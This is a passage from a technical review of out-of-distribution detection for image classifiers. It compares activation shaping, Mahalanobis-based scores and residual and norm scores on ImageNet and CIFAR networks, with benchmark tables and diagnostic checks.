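ResNet-50's last block ends with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The network then averages each of the block's 2,048 output channels over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions. A channel that responds at only a few positions gets a small average, so the resulting nonnegative vector has many small values and a few large ones.

The pooled feature vector is only loosely sparse, because a pooled feature is exactly zero only if its channel is zero at all 49 positions. Sun and colleagues tried caps at several percentiles of the ID activations, which were 0.06 at the 10th percentile, 0.50 at the 65th, 1.00 at the 90th and 2.25 at the 99th.

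With such features, the smallest values, which ASH removes, are also the closest to zero, so removing them changes the logits relatively little. The ratio S1/S2 measures how evenly activation is spread over the units. It is 1 when the remaining values hold all the activation, and at most 10 when ASH-S keeps the top tenth.

Both rules fail when some features are negative, as the four-entry example below shows. In every row, pruning keeps the top two entries, 3 and 1, so S2 is always 4.

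| Features | S1 | ASH-S factor, exp(S1/S2) | ASH-B value, S1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 5 | exp(1.25) ≈ 3.49 | 2.5 |
| (3, 1, −2, −1.8) | 0.2 | exp(0.05) ≈ 1.05 | 0.1 |
| (3, 1, −3, −2) | −1 | exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the factor reflects how activation is divided between large and small entries. In the other two, it depends mostly on how much the negative entries cancel the positive ones, and in the last row it shrinks the features instead of amplifying them. In that row, ASH-B even replaces the two largest positive features with negative numbers. Implementations may differ, since the original algorithm computes ASH-B's sum before pruning, but Guglielmo and Masana describe the value it assigns as the mean of the surviving entries, which would be 2 in every row.

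In Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt, such cancellation is built into the architecture. Just before the classifier, both normally apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each input's features. The features then sum to zero, so the ASH-S factor at that point would be exactly 1 for every input. A learned scale and shift then move the sum away from zero, but they don't guarantee that it is positive.

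Pruning causes a separate problem when features are signed, because ASH removes the lowest values rather than those closest to zero. Djurisic and colleagues chose this rule because their features were either already nonnegative or about to pass through a ReLU. In a signed vector, the lowest values include large negative ones, which the classifier may rely on as much as large positive ones. For example, pruning the second row of the table removes −2, the entry with the second-largest magnitude.

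DICE can also go wrong with signed features, because a unit's positive and negative contributions can cancel out. If a unit is strongly positive on half the images of a class and strongly negative on the other half, its average contribution is near zero, so DICE may discard its weight even though the unit affects every prediction.

Nonnegative features make the ASH-S factor well behaved, but do not ensure that it favours ID inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that, under a Gaussian model with negative values set to zero, SCALE amplifies ID inputs more than OOD inputs if the ID activations have the higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. Guglielmo and Masana found that three of OpenOOD's four standard setups violated this condition, although all four have nonnegative features. SCALE scored 4.8 AUROC points below plain energy on CIFAR-10 but above it on the other three benchmarks. At least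 two of those three gains occurred where the condition failed, so it is a poor guide to when SCALE will work.

### ConvNeXt, Vision Transformers and Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods on several ImageNet networks, tuning the older methods on held-out OOD data. The table shows AUROC averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet OOD datasets. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) is their own method.

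| Network | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 83.80 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 43.32 | 63.24 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 57.78 | 31.68 | 32.59 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 58.10 | 16.89 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 75.53 | 22.32 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

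On ConvNeXt-B, ASH-P gives a random OOD input a higher familiarity score than a random ID input about 83% of the time. Reversing the score would give a good detector, but you would need OOD data to know that it should be reversed.

Guglielmo and Masana's results suggest that pruning harms detection more than the ratio of sums does, although they attribute the failure of ASH and SCALE to the ratio. ASH-P has no scaling factor, yet it performs about as badly as ASH-S on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 and worse on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE, which uses the scaling factor without pruning, does far better than both on all three networks and beats plain energy on ConvNeXt-B.

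The table also shows that activation shaping doesn't always fail on transformers. On ViT-B/16, ReAct improves on plain energy by almost 7 points and DICE by 3. But DICE's results vary widely on networks other than ResNets. On MLP-B, an ImageNet classifier built from fully connected layers, *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports an average FPR95 of 89.7% for DICE and 74.0% for plain energy.

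RAS avoids percentiles and sums by using only the order of the activations:

1. Sort the activations of each ID image, then average the sorted vectors position by position to get a reference profile.
2. For a test input, replace its largest activation with the largest reference value, its second largest with the second, and so on.
3. Compute the energy as usual.

For example, the reference profile (2, 1, 0, −1) changes the features (3, −2, 1, −1.8) to (2, −1, 1, 0). Each unit keeps its rank, negative values cause no difficulty, and there is no threshold to tune. The profile can be computed from held-out ID images instead of the original training images, with nearly the same results.

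RAS had the lowest FPR95 of the methods in the table on every network except ResNet-50, where it scored 40.9% and SCALE scored 34.0%. Its lead was large on ConvNeXt-T, where it scored 46.3% and ReAct scored 69.5%. These figures follow OpenOOD's FPR95 convention, so they are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues. On AUROC, RAS also trailed ReAct slightly on EfficientNet-B0 and trailed ASH-S and SCALE by about a point on ImageNet-200.

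RAS gives every input the same set of values, and therefore the same feature norm, so a detector can no longer recognize an OOD input by its weak activations. This may explain why RAS lowered AUROC by 2.0 points on MNIST and 3.0 on SVHN when the ID data were CIFAR-10. RAS also does not suit every score, and combining it with ViM on the ImageNet ResNet-50 lowered ViM's AUROC from 84.3% to 82.5%.

Other recent methods still use scaling. AdaSCALE (Regmi, 2026) adjusts SCALE's percentile for each input according to how much the activations change under a small perturbation of the image, which requires an extra backward pass. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, RAS had the lower FPR95 in six of eight settings, but one or both AdaSCALE variants had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven, including ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16. Signed features therefore don't rule out scaling altogether. ActSub, from *Activation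 Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), adds a distance-based component to activation shaping, and its reported FPR95 is 4.9 points lower than SCALE's. The paper suggests that the distance component compensates for shaping's weak results on Textures, which is a different problem from negative features.

### Which causes the experiments separate

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in normalization, activation function, pooling and training recipe, and any of these could affect activation shaping. The most direct evidence is for batch normalization, because Sun and colleagues changed its statistics without changing the weights. Their results and the ResNet-18 profiles suggest that batch normalization contributes to large OOD activations in some networks but is neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

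The effect of ReLU is harder to separate. In one ResNet-50, Djurisic and colleagues moved ASH-S from after pooling to just before the last ReLU of the fourth block, where values are signed. FPR95 rose from 22.8% to 34.7%, still much lower than plain energy's 58.4%. Signed values alone therefore don't make ASH fail. But the ReLU would have removed the negative values before they reached the classifier, so pruning them did no harm, whereas a Vision Transformer's classifier uses them.

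When applied before the last ReLU of the third block, however, ASH-S cut classification accuracy to 5.2%, while pruning alone left it at 75.4%. This is probably because the values ASH-S enlarged then passed through the whole fourth block, whose stored normalization statistics do not adjust to them.

EfficientNet-B0 also suggests that negative features alone don't explain the failure. Its last activation function, SiLU, never goes below about −0.28, so its pooled features can't be more than slightly negative, yet ASH-S still scores more than 20 AUROC points below plain energy. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of the activation function, which would require training the same network with and without a ReLU before the classifier.

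Average pooling does not seem essential. VGG-16's penultimate features come from a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU, with no pooling in between, yet ASH-B reduced the network's FPR95 from 54.3% to 32.2%. ASH-S with its usual 90% pruning lowered it only to 52.1%. On DenseNet-121, ASH-B barely helped with 65% pruning, but with 90% it cut FPR95 from 50.4% to 30.4%. The best variant and pruning percentile differ even among networks with nonnegative features.

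The training recipe also matters, since SCALE's near-OOD AUROC ranged from 80.9% to 83.6% across the four versions of ResNet-50 that Xu and colleagues tested. Shaping doesn't explain all of the drop on newer networks. The AUROC of the energy score without shaping also falls, from 84.0% on ResNet-50 to 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B, so some of the problem must already be in the logits.

### Checks to run on a checkpoint

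A few thousand held-out ID images are enough to find most of these problems. The features must be the inputs to the final linear layer, after any pooling and normalization.

- Sign: count the negative activations. If there are more than a few, compute S1/S2 for each image. Values below 1 mean that cancellation is affecting the ASH-S and SCALE factor. Check also whether the largest magnitudes are negative, because ASH would then prune some of the strongest features.
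- Sparsity: measure what share of the total activation the top 10% of units hold. If features are nonnegative and the share hardly varies between images, the ASH-S factor is nearly constant and can do little to distinguish inputs.
- Upper percentiles: compare the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles with the median, and measure ID accuracy after clipping at each. On ResNet-50, clipping at the 90th percentile reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, while clipping at the 65th reduced it to 67.1% and made detection worse than no clipping.

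These checks can show that a method's assumptions fail, but not that the method will work, because that also depends on the OOD features. If plausible OOD images are available, you can compare the upper percentiles of their activations with those of ID images. ReAct has a clear reason to help only if the OOD values are higher. Sun and colleagues chose their clipping percentile using images of Gaussian noise, which they found produced the same kind of irregular, skewed activations as real OOD images. They found this on ResNet-50, so noise images may be a poor substitute on another network.

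## Checking whether features suit the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures distances and never sums or prunes the entries of h, so negative activations are not a problem for it. It does rely on assumptions about how the features of each class spread, and Müller and Hein trace many of its failures to these assumptions. Their main example is the pair of transformers mentioned earlier. A ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, a tuned recipe of augmentation and regularization, has an ImageNet accuracy of 84.5% and an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO. SwinV2-B, a newer version of Swin, has a higher accuracy of 87.1%, but its FPR95 is 58.2%. The training features of the two networks differ in ways that a user can measure without any OOD images.

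### What the score estimates and assumes

The shared covariance Σ_W pools the deviations of all training features from their class means, so it is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. Pooling helps because a single class has too few images to estimate its own covariance reliably. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so its covariance matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class.

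The score therefore needs classes with equal covariances as well as Gaussian distributions. For example, if half the classes have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and the other half have 3, the shared standard deviation is about 2.2. An OOD feature three units along that direction from the mean of a class with the smaller spread is then three of that class's standard deviations away, but only 1.3 shared standard deviations away.

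Small mismatches add up in high dimensions. If a class satisfies both assumptions, the squared distances of its images from the class mean have an average of D, the number of features, and a standard deviation of √(2D). For 1,024 features, these are 1,024 and about 45. A class with 10% more variance in every direction would have an average of 1,126, so a threshold that suited the first class would reject most ordinary images of the second.

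### Subtracting a background distance

The relative Mahalanobis score, which did much better than the plain one on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, comes from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The background is a single Gaussian with the mean μ_G and covariance Σ_0 of all training features, so the score is

min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ_G)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_G).

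Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better a feature fits the best class than it fits a background model of the training data, such as ImageNet or CIFAR.

Subtracting the background helps because the plain distance is a sum over directions, many of which may carry no information about OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues split the distance along the eigenvectors of Σ_W for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. OOD inputs lay farther out than ID inputs in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total distance. If the class means coincide in some direction, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are the same in that direction, so the subtraction cancels its contribution. Subtraction raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1% in this experiment, and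 from 83.1% to 100% in a simulation where only one direction was informative.

Subtracting the background distance can also remove useful evidence, as in the earlier three-dimensional example. Input A lies off the plane of the class means, in the third direction, where every class mean is zero. Its squared distance to the nearest class is 66, but its background distance is 65.6, so its relative score is only 0.4. About three in ten ID inputs score higher than that. Input B lies in the plane and has a relative score of almost 65.

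The trade-off is similar on average across the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested. The relative score has a lower FPR95 than the plain score on near-OOD data (58.8% versus 62.5%) but a higher one on far-OOD data (30.5% versus 29.1%). A possible explanation is that far-OOD images more often differ from the training data in directions that the classes share, but these averages are not enough to confirm this.

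Fine-tuning can remove the relative score's advantage. On a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.4% for the plain score and 93.1% for the relative one. They suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative directions. However, the relative score was more stable during training. On a classifier of genomic sequences, the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% at step 50,000 to 53.1% at step 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

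### Why feature norms cause trouble

A Gaussian in many dimensions puts nearly all its points at a similar distance from the origin. If h has mean μ, and its covariance has eigenvalues λ_i, then ‖h‖² has

mean = Σ_i λ_i + ‖μ‖² and variance = Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i),

where μ_i is the component of μ along the i-th eigenvector. With 1,024 features of variance 1 and a mean of length 32, for example, the norm would be about 45 and vary by only 2%.

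Feature norms could vary more if a few directions dominated the covariance. Müller and Hein therefore sampled from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B features and compared the samples' norms with those of the real training features. The real norms varied far more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. For the augreg ViT, the norms roughly matched the Gaussian model.

Quantile plots showed the same pattern. Each plot compares the sorted feature values along a chosen direction, after subtracting the class means and dividing by the standard deviation, with the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Gaussian features would fall on a straight diagonal line. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, departed strongly from this line at the ends, while those of the augreg ViT stayed close to it.

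For the equal-covariance assumption, they computed a variance deviation. With Σ_c the covariance of class c and A = Σ_W^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ_W) Σ_W^(−1/2), it is the average of (uᵀAu)² over all unit directions u:

deviation = [2 Tr(A²) + Tr(A)²] / [D(D + 2)],

which they then average over classes. If a class has 1 + r times the shared variance in every direction, its deviation is r². SwinV2-B's value of 0.26 therefore corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 51%, DeiT3's 0.24 to 49%, and the augreg ViT's 0.05 to 22%. Even 0.05 is well above sampling error, which for Gaussian features is about 2/n with n images per class, or 0.0015 for ImageNet.

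These violations make the Mahalanobis distance increase with the feature norm. On SwinV2-B, long features received high distances and short ones low distances, for both ID and OOD images. Müller and Hein attribute this to differences in average norm between classes. If classes with longer features also spread more widely, they inflate the shared covariance, which gives a short feature a small distance to some class mean.

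In a direct test of this dependence, the OOD features were multiplied by a constant and the ID features were left unchanged. Doubling the OOD norms brought the false positive rate to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every OOD image, as did shrinking the features to the zero vector. This probably explains why the score can miss black or single-colour images, which tend to produce small activations. On many of these networks, however, natural OOD images from NINCO had larger feature norms than ImageNet images.

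### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein propose Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length before computing the usual Mahalanobis distance. It estimates the class means and shared covariance from the normalized training features and normalizes each test feature in the same way. It needs no retraining and has no parameter to tune.

On SwinV2-B, normalization lowered the variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and straightened the quantile plots. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it also increased the number of classes with rejected images from 634 to 728 out of 1,000. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, the number would be roughly 900, so the shared covariance still fits some classes better than others.

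The table compares the deviations with FPR95 on NINCO, in percent. CLIP and EVA02 are pretraining methods. The augreg and augreg2 networks started from the same pretrained weights but were fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentations.

| Network | Deviation, raw | Deviation, normalized | FPR95, raw | FPR95, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
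| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |

Normalization helped every network here except the augreg ViT, whose norms already varied little. But the deviation does not predict how well the raw score works. ConvNeXtV2-B has more than four times the deviation of the augreg ViT but a slightly lower FPR95. Across the 11 networks with published deviations, the correlation between raw deviation and raw FPR95 is about 0.16. The drop in deviation correlates better with the drop in FPR95, at about 0.64, but that correlation disappears without SwinV2-B and augreg. A low deviation may indicate that a network doesn't need normalization, but there is little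 reason here to rank the other networks by deviation.

Normalization lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 42.5% to 34.9% across the five OpenOOD datasets and all 44 ImageNet networks. On NINCO, whose creators removed images of ImageNet classes, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Normalization improved the five-dataset average for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base model and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. Some other networks hardly changed, such as a small augreg ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, which went from 49.3% to 49.2%.

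The third exception was ResNet-50 with torchvision's v2 weights, whose average combines two opposite effects. Normalization lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. The feature norm apparently helped to detect far-OOD images on this network, and normalization discarded it.

Normalizing features before computing the relative score also helped, in 39 of 44 cases, and lowered the score's average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. With normalized features, subtracting the background no longer gave an advantage on average. Mahalanobis++ and its relative version had almost equal FPR95 on near-OOD data (52.9% and 53.3%), but Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 on far-OOD data (23.0% versus 29.3%).

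### CIFAR and synthetic images

On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein tested five pretrained transformers or ConvNeXts and three smaller convolutional networks. Normalization lowered average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%. This drop of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points on ImageNet, although they describe the CIFAR gains as smaller. The gains ranged from 14 points on a SwinV2-S to 2 on a ResNet-34, where AUROC barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of a pretrained ViT-B/16 was already 1.7% and fell to 1.2%. With normalization, the relative score's average FPR95 rose slightly on both CIFAR datasets.

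The largest changes were in networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together by comparing normalized features. For a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 59.0% to 96.8%. This loss doesn't directly constrain the length of the raw features, so a detector that uses their length can do badly even when their directions separate ID and OOD inputs well.

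Müller and Hein used 17 simple test sets of noise and other synthetic images from their earlier work with Bitterwolf, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. Normalization reduced failures from 10 to 0 on SwinV2-B and from 14 to 0 on the CLIP ViT-B/16, but 20 of 39 networks still failed at least one test. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K went from 16 failures to 15, and the corresponding DeiT3-B went from 14 to 15. Small norms therefore cannot be the only reason the Mahalanobis score misses easy images.

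### An explanation based on geometry

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a paper first released in October 2025, looked for properties of ID features that predict the score's success. They tested about twenty pretrained transformers, with ImageNet as ID data, and computed rank correlations between FPR95 and many geometric measures. They settled on the product of two:

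- Local intrinsic dimensionality, m, estimates how many directions the features explore around a typical point. If r_j is the distance from a feature to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is −1 / [(1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k)], summed over its k = 50 nearest neighbours and then averaged over features.
- The within-class spectral slope, |s|, comes from sorting the eigenvalues of Σ_W from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a few directions hold most of the variation within classes.

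Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have lower FPR95 with both the plain and the relative score. This account differs from Müller and Hein's because neither quantity measures whether the features are Gaussian or the classes have equal covariances. It also differs from measuring collapse, since shrinking every class around its mean by the same factor would lower NC1 but leave the slope unchanged.

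Janiak and colleagues first explain the product as a trade-off in which features with few local degrees of freedom need tight classes, while richer features can tolerate looser ones. They also associate a steep slope with tight classes. At a given dimensionality, a steeper slope should therefore improve detection, but it also raises the product, and a lower product means better detection.

Their second explanation fits the result better. Writing δ for the deviation h − μ_c, they factor the squared Mahalanobis distance as

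‖δ‖² × Σ_i p_i / λ_i,

where p_i is the share of ‖δ‖² that lies along the i-th eigenvector of Σ_W. If the eigenvalues differ greatly, two ID features equally far from their class mean can get very different scores, depending on direction. ID scores then vary more, which can make them overlap with OOD scores.

To check the mechanism, they randomly rotated the deviations, which changed the variability of the second factor and left the first unchanged. They also replaced each feature's shares p_i with the average shares, which made the second factor constant. Both outcomes follow from the formula, so these checks confirm the decomposition but don't show that unstable ID scores cause detection errors.

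A more practical test is whether we can use the measurements to choose how strongly to normalize. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature by ‖h‖^β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged, β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++, and other values shrink or stretch the norms to different degrees. For each network, they compute m|s| from ID data for values of β between −2 and 2, then pick the β at the curve's most pronounced turning point. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the five OpenOOD datasets.

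| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 networks | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| ViT-S/16, augreg | 51.0 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| EVA02-L | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

The average gain over full normalization is only 0.4 points. The method helps more on the two larger augreg ViTs, where it avoids most or all of the damage from normalizing and needs no OOD data to do so. But on EVA02-L it does worse than either fixed choice.

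The rule is also hard to derive from the theory. It usually selects the β with the highest m|s|, although across networks a lower m|s| goes with better detection. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the two relationships need not agree. They also fitted a formula with m, |s| and the curvature of the spectrum to predict how the variability of ID scores changes with β. Within networks, the median rank correlation was 0.54 and the interquartile range was 0.67, so at least a quarter of the networks had a correlation of 0.33 or less.

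Absolute results from the two studies are not comparable. For the same EVA02-L checkpoint, Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 90.1% and a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 19.7%, while Janiak and colleagues report 84.8% and 37.0%. A different FPR95 convention could explain part of the FPR95 gap but none of the accuracy gap, so the studies probably differ in how they prepared the images or computed the predictions.

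### What to measure on a given network

Knowing that a network is a transformer is not enough to justify choosing the Mahalanobis distance. There is some evidence that the distance suits transformers, such as the relative score doing better on OpenOOD's transformers than on its ResNets. But in Müller and Hein's study, the raw score's FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 31.3% to 69.8% across six ViT-B/16 checkpoints. The two checkpoints at the extremes, augreg and augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in fine-tuning. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, slightly beat the best of the six.

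Four measurements on ID data are more informative than the name of the architecture:

- Norm histogram by class: plot the feature norms of each class, then draw samples from the fitted Gaussians and plot theirs. Real norms that vary much more than the sampled ones, or whose averages differ strongly between classes, are a reason to normalize.
- Quantile plots: centre the features by class and compare their quantiles with a normal distribution, using several random directions and some eigenvectors with large and small eigenvalues. Heavy tails in only a few directions are easy to miss with a single plot.
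- Variance deviation: compute it before and after normalization. With few images per class, compare it with the sampling error of about 2/n. At 50 images per class that error is already 0.04, close to the augreg ViT's whole deviation.
- Correlation of score with norm: compute Mahalanobis distances for held-out ID images and plot them against the norms. If short features consistently get small distances, short OOD features are likely to be accepted too.

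A further check that needs no images is to compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of the zero vector, min_c μ_cᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ μ_c. If this is below the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the raw score will accept any input whose features are close enough to zero.

If the norms are steady and uncorrelated with the score, as on the augreg ViT, normalization corrects little and may lower detection performance by a few points. Otherwise Mahalanobis++ is the better default, but the ResNet-50 result is a reason to test both versions on far-OOD images. Black, single-colour and noise images are easy to generate and can reveal failures that remain after normalization.

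## When residual, subspace and norm scores carry the signal

The scores in this section mostly compare lengths, whereas the Mahalanobis distance weights every direction in feature space. Given an origin and a subspace that holds most of the ID variation, each feature vector splits into a part within the subspace, of length a, and a part orthogonal to it, of length b. Its full length is n = √(a² + b²). A residual score uses b, a norm score uses n, and NECO uses the ratio a/n.

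The invented values below show how the three can disagree.

| Feature | Inside, a | Outside, b | Full length, n | Ratio, a/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID input | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.98 |
| OOD input that leaves the subspace | 10 | 6 | 11.7 | 0.86 |
| OOD input with weak activations | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

Residual scores work only when ID features occupy few directions and OOD features leave them, while norm scores work only when OOD inputs activate the network less than ID inputs do. Smaller OOD norms can undermine residual scores, because halving a feature's length also halves its residual. In the last row, the OOD input has a smaller residual than a typical ID input, so a residual score would rank it as more familiar.

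### ViM: residual plus energy

ViM uses both kinds of evidence. It shifts the origin to absorb the biases, measures the residual r outside a d-dimensional principal subspace of the training features, and multiplies r by a constant α to get a virtual logit. The OOD score is the softmax probability of this extra logit.

In *ViM*, Wang and colleagues show that this ranks inputs in the same order as

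αr − log Σ_c exp(z_c),

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. The constant α matches the scales of the two terms but does not measure how useful the residual is, so ViM gives an uninformative residual no less weight.

The table shows their 2022 results with ImageNet as ID data. Each value is the AUROC averaged over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, the last of which contains images selected to fool OOD detectors. BiT is a 101-layer ResNet with group normalization, and RepVGG is another convolutional network. Only ViT and Swin were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

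| Network | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| RepVGG | 76.4 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.1 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| DeiT-B | 72.8 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

ViM had the highest average AUROC of the nine methods on every network. On DeiT, however, its FPR95 was 70.0%, worse than softmax probability's 66.4%. The comparison predates ASH and SCALE. ViM also later did worse than softmax probability on near-OOD data with OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

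The residual's usefulness depends on both the OOD data and the network. With BiT, the residual alone reached an AUROC of 97.7% on Textures, where the average residual was 8.16, but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, where the average was 4.65. With ViT-B/16, it did better on iNaturalist (98.6%) than on Textures (92.2%). According to *ViM*'s supplement, the residual also did better on Textures with the other two convolutional networks and on iNaturalist with the other two transformers.

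Pretraining on ImageNet-21K cannot fully explain this split, because DeiT was not pretrained on it. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that ViT responds strongly to local patches, so a texture that resembles part of an ImageNet object can look in-distribution.

### NECO: the share of a feature inside the subspace

NECO multiplies the ratio by the largest logit:

(‖Pᵀh‖ / ‖h‖) × max_c z_c,

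where the columns of P are the first d principal components of the training features. The ratio doesn't change if h doubles in length, but the largest logit usually does, so the product brings back some information about length and class.

Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the ratio by observing that the mean OOD feature is orthogonal to the ID class means. That observation covers only the mean, so the detector also depends on individual OOD features falling outside the subspace.

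They tested the two factors separately on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC averaged over ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places365.

| Network | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | NECO | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 76.8 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| DeiT-B | 75.9 | 60.1 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 78.9 | 74.3 |

On DeiT, the ratio alone is a poor detector, and most of NECO's performance comes from the logit. NECO still had the lowest FPR95 on that network, at 63.9%, although its AUROC was below softmax probability's. This is the opposite of ViM's result on DeiT, so which subspace score looks better can depend on the metric.

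These results are probably optimistic, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the best d separately for each OOD test set. On SwinV2-B, the best d ranged from 70 to 670. For practical use, they suggest taking enough components to explain at least 90% of the variance in the training features.

Their ResNet-50 also appears to be a different checkpoint from OpenOOD's. The energy score's AUROC on iNaturalist was 50.9% with theirs and 90.6% with OpenOOD's. The OpenOOD figure appears in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023), which also tested NECO on OpenOOD's networks. NECO averaged 85.9% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, against 84.0% for energy, and both averaged 90.0% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

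### NCI: alignment with a class weight, plus the norm

Liu and Qin's own score, NCI, needs no principal components. If c is the predicted class and μ_G is the mean training feature, the score is

w_cᵀ(h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖ + η‖h‖₁,

and a low value points to OOD. The first term is the cosine between the centred feature and the class weight, multiplied by the weight's length. The second uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute activations, with a strength η that they choose using images of Gaussian noise.

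NCI's first term relies on two properties of neural collapse: features shrink to their class means, and those means align with the classifier weights. If both hold, every centred ID feature points along the weight vector of its class. Collapse can be partial, as long as ID features align with their weights more closely than OOD features do. The second term requires OOD features to have smaller norms than ID features.

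The table shows FPR95 averaged over the OpenOOD datasets. The averages are calculated from Liu and Qin's results for each dataset because a few of their printed averages are off by about a point.

| ID data and network | Nearest neighbours | ViM | SCALE | NCI without norm | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 70.7 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
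| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| ImageNet, SwinV2-B | 75.7 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 68.5 | 65.8 |

NCI performs best only on SwinV2-B, but it avoids SCALE's large failure on CIFAR-10. The norm term lowers FPR95 by 6 points on ResNet-50, by 1 to 3 points on the transformers and not at all on the CIFAR-10 network.

The type of norm also matters. On ResNet-50, adding the largest activation (the L∞ norm) left average AUROC at 84.4%. The usual Euclidean norm raised it to 85.8%, and the L1 norm to about 88.6%. This is likely because OOD images produce a few very large activations on this network, which ReAct clips. These activations dominate the L∞ norm and weigh heavily in the Euclidean norm, so they can hide weaker activation elsewhere.

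### Do OOD inputs have shorter features?

The feature norm may help separate ID from OOD images because training favours long feature vectors for ID images but puts no such pressure on unfamiliar ones. When an image is correctly classified, lengthening its feature vector widens the gaps between logits and lowers the cross-entropy, apart from the effect of the bias. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes this pressure, but also notes that unrecognizable images can still activate a network's filters.

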